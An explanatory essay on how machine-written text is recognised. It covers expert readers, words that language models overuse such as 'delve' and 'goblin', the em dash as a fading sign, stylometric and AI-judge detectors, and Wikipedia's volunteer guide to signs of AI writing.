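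The article experts judged one article at a time, so pairing doesn't explain their success. It also can't fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. In one of their tests, each pair of Chinese student essays could contain two human texts, two machine texts or one of each, and three annotators still averaged 97%.

The studies also chose readers for different purposes. Russell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well people can do at best, so they looked for people likely to be good at spotting machine-written text. The profile experiments measured how well ordinary people do. An editor can't assume that a colleague is one of the best readers, but can test the colleague on texts of known origin.

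### Practised readers and the models of 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of practised readers on models released in 2026. Wang and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, but its machine texts came from older models such as GPT-4o. The experts' record against o1-pro, a model released in December 2024, is encouraging because none of them had used a model of that kind before. But the copyeditor's accuracy fell sharply on the same articles, which shows how quickly one person's method can stop working.

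Software provides indirect evidence that current machine text is still recognisable. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge texts, using a simple request and no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, as many as the latest Pangram detector, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. So GPT-4o's weak results with the experts' guidebook no longer apply to the best models.

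Current models still have individual habits, too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One clue was that Gemini's news articles kept giving invented people the same common names, much like the Emilys and Sarahs of 2024. However, a program may recognise a text by patterns that no person would notice, so these results don't show how well a practised reader would do.

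Programs are also far cheaper. Russell and colleagues spent $865 on each expert for 300 articles, so a panel of five cost about $14 per article. Desai and colleagues put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per thousand documents, or about 3 cents each.

Texts that combine human and machine work are harder to recognise, even for the best programs. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised machine prose in 96.5% of texts that a model had both planned and written, but only 81.2% of those in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the wording. The article experts were not tested on such mixed texts, because every machine article they saw came entirely from a model.

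Practised readers may keep their skill longer if they rely on a text's content and structure. *StoryScope* (2026) argues that surface signs increasingly disappear with new model versions or simple edits, while changing how a story works takes a substantial rewrite. Its software used only features of the narrative to tell human stories from machine ones, and scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The machine stories stated their themes more openly, tied up causes and effects more neatly and kept more closely to chronological order. A person can look for these traits, but the score comes from software that compared more than 61,000 stories.

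## "Delve" and "goblin": how overused words appear and fade

The experts who judged news articles mentioned vocabulary more often than any other clue. The most famous example of machine vocabulary is "delve", which was rare in research papers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its use then rose quickly and began to decline in 2024. Researchers can track these changes because public databases hold millions of dated abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers.

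### The rise of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in the first four months of 2024. They also had GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. They found 21 words that had become much more common in PubMed for no obvious reason and that appeared more often in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the real ones. These include "delve", "intricate" and "underscores".

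Many such words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. In *Delving Into PubMed Records*, Matsui (2025) tracked 135 terms that earlier research had linked to language models. Their use began to climb in 2020 and accelerated in 2023 and 2024, so ChatGPT didn't cause all of the increase between 2020 and 2024.

### Measuring excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, allowed for such trends by estimating how common each word would have been without language models, a method borrowed from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using 15.1 million PubMed abstracts, they calculated the share containing each word in 2021 and 2022, then extended the trend in a straight line to 2024. If the share had fallen between those two years, they used the 2022 share instead,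 to avoid overestimating the word's excess use.

Suppose 8% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 9% in 2022. The word is gaining one percentage point a year, so the expected share for 2024 is 11%. If the actual share is 15%, then

gap = 15% − 11% = 4 percentage points

ratio = 15% / 11% ≈ 1.4

The ratio is better for finding rare words such as "delves", which had a ratio of 28, and the gap is better for finding common words such as "potential", which had a gap of 5.2 percentage points.

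There were 454 unusually common words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. Nearly all of the 2021 words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", were about research topics. Of the 2024 words, 379 were stylistic, and two thirds of those were verbs.

### From extra words to a share of abstracts

The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited. In the example above, suppose models edited 200 of 1,000 abstracts. The word appears in 11% of the other 800, or 88 abstracts, and in 31% of the edited ones, or 62. That makes 150 abstracts, or 15%, compared with an expected 110. The gap is therefore 40 abstracts, a fifth of the number that models edited. It leaves out the 138 edited abstracts that don't contain the word and the 22 that would have contained it anyway.

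In general,

gap = share of abstracts edited × (word's rate in edited abstracts − word's rate in the others)

The difference in brackets can't be greater than 1, so the share edited is at least as large as the gap. This holds only if the projection is right. If researchers had started to use the word more often on their own, the gap would include abstracts that no model had edited.

A single word gives a low minimum for the share of abstracts that models processed, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts containing at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", gave 13.4. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year.

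The true share was probably much higher. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found that "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts they studied from December 2025, against an expected 33%. This gap implies that models touched at least 17% of abstracts. An abstract that would have contained the word anyway can't add to the gap, so they divided the gap by 1 minus the expected share, which raised the minimum to 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Using the group of words that gave the highest minimum, they estimated that models had helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, which give authors more text to edit, the December figure was 89%.

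These estimates cover only open-access papers, and they count a paper even if a model edited just one paragraph. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share, but it was given the correct rate of each word in human writing. For real papers, Holzwarth and colleagues had to project that rate three years ahead, which is the least certain step.

### The decline

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined almost 1.3 million abstracts posted between 2018 and 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal publishes them. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and began to fall in April. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising.

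The decline appeared later in journals, probably because they take months to publish an article. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched the full text of 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. For five of those terms, the table gives the share of articles that contained each one.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
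|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which covers fields from mathematics to the health sciences, ranks "delve" first among the words that rose and then dropped.

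### "Delve" in speech

A researcher can paste "delve" from a chatbot without adopting the word, but in unscripted speech people choose their own words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for the word in podcasts. The current version of their study covers about 825,000 episodes released up to April 2026 that software classified as unscripted. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate in science and technology podcasts, but only 9% above it in a sample drawn from all categories.

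*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar increase in words such as "significant" in talks at machine-learning conferences, though speakers often prepare those talks in writing.

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot can change a person's vocabulary. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

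People who pick up a word in this way add to the gap that Kobak and colleagues measured, even if no model edits their writing. The effect is probably small for "delve". Its 44% increase in speech is far smaller than the 28-fold excess of "delves" in abstracts, although podcast speakers and biomedical researchers are different groups.

### Why "delve" declined

"Delve" could have declined because fewer researchers used language models, because authors began to delete the word, or because newer models used it less.

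The number of people using models doesn't seem to have fallen. Use of "underscore" kept rising, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that the share of abstracts written with a model's help rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

Geng and Trotta attribute the decline to authors avoiding the words. In March and April 2024, researchers published papers that named "intricate", "realm" and other words as typical of ChatGPT. Use of the words began to fall almost at once, before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May. Speakers in the podcasts also seem to have avoided "delve". In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample from all categories. The word's reputation explains this better than speakers copying newer models that rarely use "delve", because Yakura and colleagues found no matching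 decline in other words that ChatGPT avoids.

Researchers had named "underscore" as an overused word too, so its continued rise is hard to explain by authors avoiding the words on such lists. Changes in the models probably account for some of the difference. When Yakura and colleagues had successive GPT models edit human-written texts, GPT-5 showed a much weaker preference for "delve" than the early models.

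*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) provides similar evidence from Korean. The words that became less common in 2026 were the ones that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, used most, while the words still becoming more common were typical of 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The fading words include ordinary verbs meaning "contribute" and "emphasize", which writers had little reason to avoid.

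The likeliest explanation is that authors started the decline of "delve" in the spring of 2024 and newer models then continued it.

### Why models overuse some words

Juzek and Ward first looked for the cause in the kinds of text that models learn from. Their 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and research abstracts than in GPT-3.5's writing. Another theory was that ChatGPT learned "delve" from the people who rated its answers, because the word might be more common in the English they speak, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of English from different countries, but it has only about a million words for most countries, which is too few to measure such a rare word.

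A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after post-training. Each version continued the same 9,853 half-finished abstracts. The post-trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. This suggests that post-training caused the overuse, but it doesn't show that people's rankings did, because post-training also included example answers.

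Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. Participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines chose between two versions of an abstract, one with more of the words that post-training had made common. They chose that version in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between abstracts. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference. If the preference is real, training could magnify it, as in the earlier example of the two synonyms.

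The experiment left out "delve" because many people already disliked it. People's ratings remain a plausible reason ChatGPT overused the word, but researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect the model's training.

### How OpenAI traced "goblin"

OpenAI did inspect the model's training in the case of "goblin". After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the release and "gremlin" 52% more common, but this didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

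With GPT-5.4, the creatures became even more common, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

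OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI says a feedback loop can strengthen such a habit. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become examples for later fine-tuning, and the examples make the model even more likely to use the words. Many of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found that the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

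OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then used creature words less. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with those words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming assistant, Codex, to suppress them.

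This is much better evidence of a cause than anyone has published for "delve", but OpenAI's account doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the reward.

### How long each word was useful

"Delve" was most useful for judging a single research paper in 2023 and 2024. If human use stayed at its 2021 level, models were responsible for the word in about 90% of the MDPI articles that contained "delve" in 2024, and in 78% of those in 2025. But even in 2024, about 95% of articles didn't contain that form of the word, so a reader who relied on it would have missed most papers written with a model's help. The word also couldn't show whether a model had written the whole paper or only polished a paragraph.

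Overused words have stayed useful for longer to researchers measuring millions of papers. They can estimate the overall share influenced by models without classifying every paper correctly, and they can use hundreds of words at once. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 style words from 2024 were still more common in 2025 than before ChatGPT. Researchers can also update their lists. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) selected new words for each year and estimated that models had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. Such estimates will become less certain with time, because it gets harder to say how people would have written without ChatGPT.

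"Goblin" was a sign of ChatGPT's writing from about November 2025 until at least April 2026, when OpenAI published its account. An unexpected goblin in an explanation of computer code might have made a reader suspicious, but nobody can calculate how strong that evidence was, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of responses that contained the word or compare it with human writing. The 175% increase only compares ChatGPT with its own earlier output. For OpenAI, which could count the word across all of ChatGPT's responses, "goblin" was a useful clue to a faulty reward.

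## The em dash: a famous sign removed by model updates

The em dash is the long dash that sets off a phrase or breaks a sentence in two. Most keyboards have no key for it, so people type it with a shortcut, a menu or their word processor's autocorrect. A language model produces it as easily as a comma. In 2025 the em dash probably became the best-known sign of machine writing. By September 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic used it far less than people do.

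### From "ChatGPT hyphen" to the Nike post

Recruiters and LinkedIn users were already discussing the sign in late 2024, according to Crick (2026), in *Who will speak for the em dash?* In March 2025, someone complained about the "ChatGPT hyphen" in a fashion brand's advertising, a podcast clip repeated the phrase, and it spread. The suspicion had some basis. GPT-3.5 hardly used em dashes, but GPT-4o, released in May 2024, used about ten times as many, writes the blogger Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*

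The em dash was only ever a sign of some models. Plagiarism Today's *Em Dashes, Hyphens and Spotting AI Writing* (2025) reports a small test from June 2025 in which ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the Chinese model DeepSeek used many dashes, Claude used two, and the chatbots from Google and Meta used none.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would finally follow users' instructions not to use em dashes. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that this changed nothing for users who didn't give the instruction, and that some who did still got em dashes.

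OpenAI's models soon began to use fewer dashes without being asked. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model when Freeburg published the results in March 2026, used 1.43. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so some human authors use dashes more often than even GPT-4.1 did.

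People kept treating the em dash as a sign of machine-written text. On May 17, 2026, Nike congratulated the tennis player Jannik Sinner in a post that ended "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." Drucker (2026) reports in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* that social media users accused the company of using AI, but gives no evidence of who or what wrote the post.

The dash alone was weak evidence. At the average rates in Freeburg's essays, a text as short as the post (31 words) would contain a dash about 10% of the time if a person wrote it, 25% if Claude Opus 4.6 did and 4% if GPT-5.4 did. A dash was therefore about 2.6 times as likely in Claude's text as in a person's, but less than half as likely in GPT-5.4's. Advertising may differ from essays, but the calculation shows how much the strength of the evidence depended on which model people suspected.

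### Why models used so many dashes

The most direct evidence comes from Altman's interview with the podcast host Theo Von. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman said that users had liked em dashes, so OpenAI made ChatGPT use more of them, and that ChatGPT now used too many. This points to post-training as the cause, but it is a single remark.

Freeburg's measurements also point to post-training, because models trained on broadly similar web text differed greatly in how often they used em dashes. The table shows seven of the twelve models. For the last column, Freeburg also told the models to write plain prose, without headings, lists or bold text.

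| Model | Company | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With formatting forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Freeburg's own theory traces models' em dashes to their training text, much of which uses Markdown, a system for formatting plain text with symbols such as hyphens and asterisks. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash remains in ordinary prose because it is also normal punctuation. Forbidding formatting removed only 14% of GPT-4.1's dashes, which fits the theory. But the same instruction removed 98% of Claude Opus 4.6's dashes and all of Gemini's. Freeburg attributes these differences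 to post-training and concedes that the theory is hard to test because it can explain either result.

Freeburg also compared a small Llama model before and after post-training. The earlier version used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the later one used none. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a tendency that post-training can strengthen or suppress. But that rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, is far below the human average, so it doesn't show that the first stage of training makes a model overuse dashes.

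Goedecke's preferred explanation is that the models learned the dash from old books. Dashes peaked in English around 1860, at about 0.35% of the number of words, compared with 0.25 to 0.275% in recent decades. AI companies started scanning printed books to get more training text, and Anthropic began in February 2024. If OpenAI did this between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the timing would fit. The size of the effect is harder to explain, because a model that matched the 1860 average would write 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Some novels come closer to that rate, such as *Jane Eyre*, which has one dash every 90 words. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why the models don't otherwise write like *Moby-Dick*.

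In Drucker's article, the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal offers a similar explanation, that companies give more weight to text by celebrated authors, who use many dashes. Neither version explains why companies' models differ so much. Ocal also said in June 2026 that the models' default behavior hadn't changed much, which was already wrong for GPT-5.4.

Other theories have less support. One is that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers passed on the habits of their own English. Goedecke tested this with a collection of Nigerian texts and found that dashes made up 0.022% of words, less than a tenth of the general rate. That figure may be too low, because some text collections replace em dashes with hyphens. The theory that dashes save tokens or leave a model more ways to continue a sentence would also apply to GPT-3.5, which didn't overuse them.

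Post-training is therefore the best-supported explanation for how often a given model uses dashes. Why users or raters liked them remains unclear.

### Preprints and press releases

The dash also spread in documents people publish under their own names. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined 69,632 papers from medRxiv, a website for health research that journals haven't yet reviewed. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.23% of the papers had at least one em dash in their Discussion section. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The delay makes sense if GPT-3.5 rarely used dashes. A change in medRxiv's software is an unlikely cause, because dashes didn't become noticeably more common in acknowledgments or data statements, which authors have little reason to polish with a model.

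If authors' own use stayed at 4.23%, models were responsible for the dashes in about four fifths of the 2025 Discussions that contained any. A dash here was good evidence that a model had helped, at least with editing. But most model-assisted papers would have had no dashes in their Discussions if the true share of such papers was close to the estimates for biomedical abstracts. Czuma warns against using the dash to judge a single paper, because some people like dashes and anyone can delete them.

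The evidence from politics is weaker. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), the share of congressional press releases with an em dash directly between two words rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8% in 2025. By the same reasoning, models would account for about half of the 2025 releases with such a dash. But new staff arrived after the 2024 election and may have brought their own habits. The study also failed one of its planned checks. Press releases often open with a place name and a dash, which Czuma's software was meant to remove, but it left a dash near the start of about 5% of them, above the planned limit of 2%. Later tests suggest these remaining dashes don't explain the rise.

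The medRxiv share was still 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Neither study covers the period since the newest models largely stopped using em dashes.

### What a dash is worth now

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, measured how models changed by comparing 10,000 human-written web articles from before ChatGPT with articles nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. Claude Opus 5 used them at about the human rate.

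Graphite then added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later that month, and compared ten models on 9,974 matched topics. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.015, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

Suppose that dashes fall at random. A 500-word text by Opus 5 would then contain 1.46 of them on average, and

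chance of at least one dash = 1 − e^(−1.46) ≈ 77%

Opus 5.5 averages 0.0075 em dashes per 500-word article, and the chance that an article contains at least one is about 0.7%. If people use em dashes at the same rate as Opus 5, a person's article is about a hundred times as likely to contain one as an article by Opus 5.5. An em dash would then not help distinguish a person's article from one by Opus 5.

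Readers rarely know which model might have written a text. If Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Astra each wrote a third of machine-written articles, then on the same assumptions about 31% of those articles would contain a dash, compared with 77% of human articles. A dash would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, making it mild evidence of a human writer. In 2025, when many people used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a dash would have been evidence of a machine writer.

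In real text, em dashes cluster. They often come in pairs around a phrase, and some writers use them throughout a text while others never do. Most of the medRxiv papers had none in their Discussion sections, but a single section can contain dozens. At a given average rate, clustering means that fewer texts contain any dashes. If half of all writers never used them and the other half used them at twice the average rate, only 47% of 500-word human articles would contain at least one, instead of the 77% expected if dashes fell at random.

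A dash would still be strong evidence against Opus 5.5, about 60 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. The absence of dashes would be much less informative, because with this clustering Opus 5.5 is only 1.9 times as likely as a person to write a dash-free article, compared with 4.3 times with random scatter.

Clustering also means that ten dashes in an essay may all come from one person's habit. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if each dash were separate evidence would greatly overstate the case against the writer.

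### New signs replace the famous ones

Graphite also looked for other tells, counting any sufficiently common word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers. It found nearly 13,000 across the original nine models, and 65% of them were each specific to one company's family of models. For example, GPT-6 Astra favored "rather than" and "not simply", while Gemini 3.1 Pro favored formal transitions such as "furthermore". An earlier paper, *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, also found that models in a family tend to share writing patterns, and that a detector trained on one family performs poorly on others.

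Tells also change between models in the same family. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as its successor, Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The two models shared 45% of all the tells found in either one. Astra had about 3,700 tells and Sol slightly fewer, so they must have had roughly 2,300 in common. A reader with a complete list of Sol's tells would therefore already know about 60% of Astra's.

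Claude's total fell from 3,746 tells in Opus 4 to 2,666 in Opus 5, but only slightly further, to 2,548, in Opus 5.5, the latest version. A weakness of this count is that a phrase a model uses twice as often as people do counts the same as one it uses a hundred times as often.

Graphite also measured how far each model's overall word choice was from that of the human articles. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, closer to human writing than Opus 5 at 0.064. Astra scored 0.109, slightly further than Sol at 0.101, even though Astra used Graphite's set of well-known tells less often than people do. A model can therefore lose well-known tells without its writing becoming more human overall. Druck suspects that AI companies deliberately remove the signs people complain about, as with single words such as "goblin", but Graphite's data can't show why a model changed.

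These results come from Graphite, an agency that sells marketing services, although it has published its data for others to check. Graphite gave each model one fixed prompt that did not ask it to imitate a person or avoid known habits, and every text was a web article. The figures might be quite different for student essays or for users who ask for a particular style. The human writers' rates also date from before ChatGPT, and some people say they have since given up dashes to avoid suspicion.

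### Comparing Graphite with independent studies

For *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026), The Economist gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its own articles and had them write full versions without searching the web. It then compared 1.2 million words of human and machine text, and checked the results against American journalism and popular novels. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or the other models. The ChatGPT result agrees with Graphite's. The small disagreement about Claude could come from differences in the model versions or the human texts.

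The models in The Economist's test also used fewer commas and semicolons than people, hardly any parentheses, and longer sentences. The test's design probably explains part of this, because a model working from a summary has no interviews to quote. ChatGPT and Claude often used constructions such as "not X but Y". Graphite similarly found that Astra described what things aren't 12 times as often as the human writers did. Nike's post also used this kind of construction, which was a better reason for suspicion than its dash.

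The Economist concludes that machine prose becomes more like human prose with every update. Graphite's measure of word choice supports this for recent versions of Claude but not for Astra, whose word choice was further from that of human writing than GPT-4.1's was.

Some broader features may last longer than particular phrases. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts by eight downloadable models. The texts included encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, research abstracts, answers and stories. Two features, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly a text spreads its use of different words), were useful almost everywhere. Both were higher in machine text. A simple program using all 14 features was right 91.7% of the time.

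The program did worse on some recent models. When Shan and colleagues trained and tested it on individual models, accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. At around 80% accuracy, with equal error rates on human and machine text, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if one text in ten is machine-written, about 31% of flagged texts will be machine-written. A model's release date alone doesn't explain the lower scores. OpenAI released two models together, and accuracy was 79.5% for the larger and 98.8% for the smaller.

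More capable AI judges can compensate for the loss of a sign such as the em dash. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) had 15 models from three generations write texts and then judge those texts along with 1,000 human ones. Most texts were 150 to 300 words long. Judges from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52.0% of the time on average, and those from 2026 were right 93.7% of the time. Newer models' writing was harder to recognise, and Claude Opus 4.7's was the hardest. But the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2%, and its lowest score was 94.2%, on its own texts.

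The model judges' explanations don't provide a reliable list of signs. The models often associated generic, highly structured writing with machines, but they treated coherence as evidence of both human and machine writing. They sometimes mistook machine text for human writing because it included specific details. A model can classify a text correctly even when its explanation wouldn't help a person judge the next one.

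### Generated text and edited text

Many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. Shan and colleagues studied this by having three models edit 1,000 human texts in many ways, from correcting grammar to adding detail. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. Fully machine-written texts had higher entropy than human ones, so the edited versions didn't look like a weaker form of machine writing.

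The program that used the 14 features had an AUROC of 0.98 when separating edited texts from fully machine-written ones, but only 0.80 when separating them from untouched human ones. EditLens, a detector designed to recognise editing, reached 0.97 on the second task, so editing leaves traces that these features miss.

The clearest effect of the models' editing was a fall in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, rather than words like "the" and "of". The average fall was 3.1 times the standard deviation of the changes, so the models made a similar change to almost every text. But lexical density also varies between people, so a low value may be a writer's normal style. A teacher can measure the change directly only by comparing the essay with the student's earlier draft.

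## Wikipedia's list of signs and the tools that edit them out

Graphite found its signs by running software over thousands of matched articles, while Wikipedia's volunteers compile theirs by hand from text that people have tried to add to the encyclopedia. Their list, *Signs of AI writing*, is meant to help editors find machine-written text, but less than six months after its release in August 2025, an entrepreneur had turned it into a tool for hiding the signs.

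### What the guide lists

A volunteer group called WikiProject AI Cleanup maintains the guide. It is an advice page, so it doesn't have the force of policy, and the wider community of editors hasn't reviewed it. Most entries describe a pattern, list typical phrases and show examples from Wikipedia.

| Kind of sign | Example in the guide | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated importance | The founding of a statistics office as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics" | Rewording |
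| Stock vocabulary | "Vibrant", "tapestry", "testament" | Rewording |
| Formatting | Asterisks around words that should be bold | Reformatting |
| Leftover chatbot text | "I hope this helps" | Deleting it |
| Unfinished reference | A note asking someone to paste in a Spotify address | Finding the real address |
| Invented source | A 1967 paper by an engineer who had died more than 30 years earlier | Finding a real source or removing the claim |

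Wikipedia's editors say that models inflate a subject's importance because they tend to produce wording that would fit many subjects. In their example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is more flattering and less informative. Recent models are often vague in a different way. They may write that sources associated a person with a company's leadership instead of calling the person its chief executive.

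The guide also groups overused words by period. It has 19 entries for 2023 to mid-2024, including "delve", but only four for mid-2025 to mid-2026. The newest list, for the period since then, has 13 entries, such as "quietly", "steady" and "dependable", none of which is on the first list. Published research supports including many of the older words. For the newest list, the editors cite only one website's review of GPT-6 Astra, so the words that should be most useful for detecting text from current models have the weakest support.

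Editors also retire signs. When FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted the guide in October 2025, the em dash was still listed as current. A year later, the editors had moved it to a section for signs of older models.

### Warnings against false accusations

The editors warn that one or two of the listed words may be a coincidence, but they consider many of them in a single edit one of the strongest signs. They also name several signs that don't work, including perfect grammar, formal prose and missing sources. Editors had marked more than 570,000 Wikipedia articles as needing citations, most of them from before language models.

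The guide advises against relying on detectors alone, or too much on one's own judgment, because false accusations can drive new contributors away. Recent versions of Claude moved closer to human writing on Graphite's measure of word choice, so the guide needs correcting where it cites Graphite to say that machine text isn't becoming more like human writing.

### Traces of copying

Some of the signs have nothing to do with style. They appear when someone copies a chatbot's answer into Wikipedia without checking it.

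Leftover phrases and formatting are good evidence, but anyone who rereads the text can delete them. Invented sources are harder to fix, because rewording the text doesn't make them real. In one example, ChatGPT cited two nonexistent papers in a passage about Ohm's law. Each came with a DOI, a permanent number that identifies an article, but the numbers belonged to other papers.

Editors can check some references almost mechanically. The last digit of a modern ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is calculated from the other twelve, so an invented ISBN is valid only about one time in ten. A draft from May 2025 cited a book whose ISBN included a countdown from 9 to 1 and had 14 digits instead of 13.

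Newer chatbots can search the web, so the sources they cite often exist. An editor then has to check whether the source supports the claim, which takes longer than checking that it exists. Another example in the guide cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative* for a statement about Edmund Burke, but a search of the book finds no mention of Burke.

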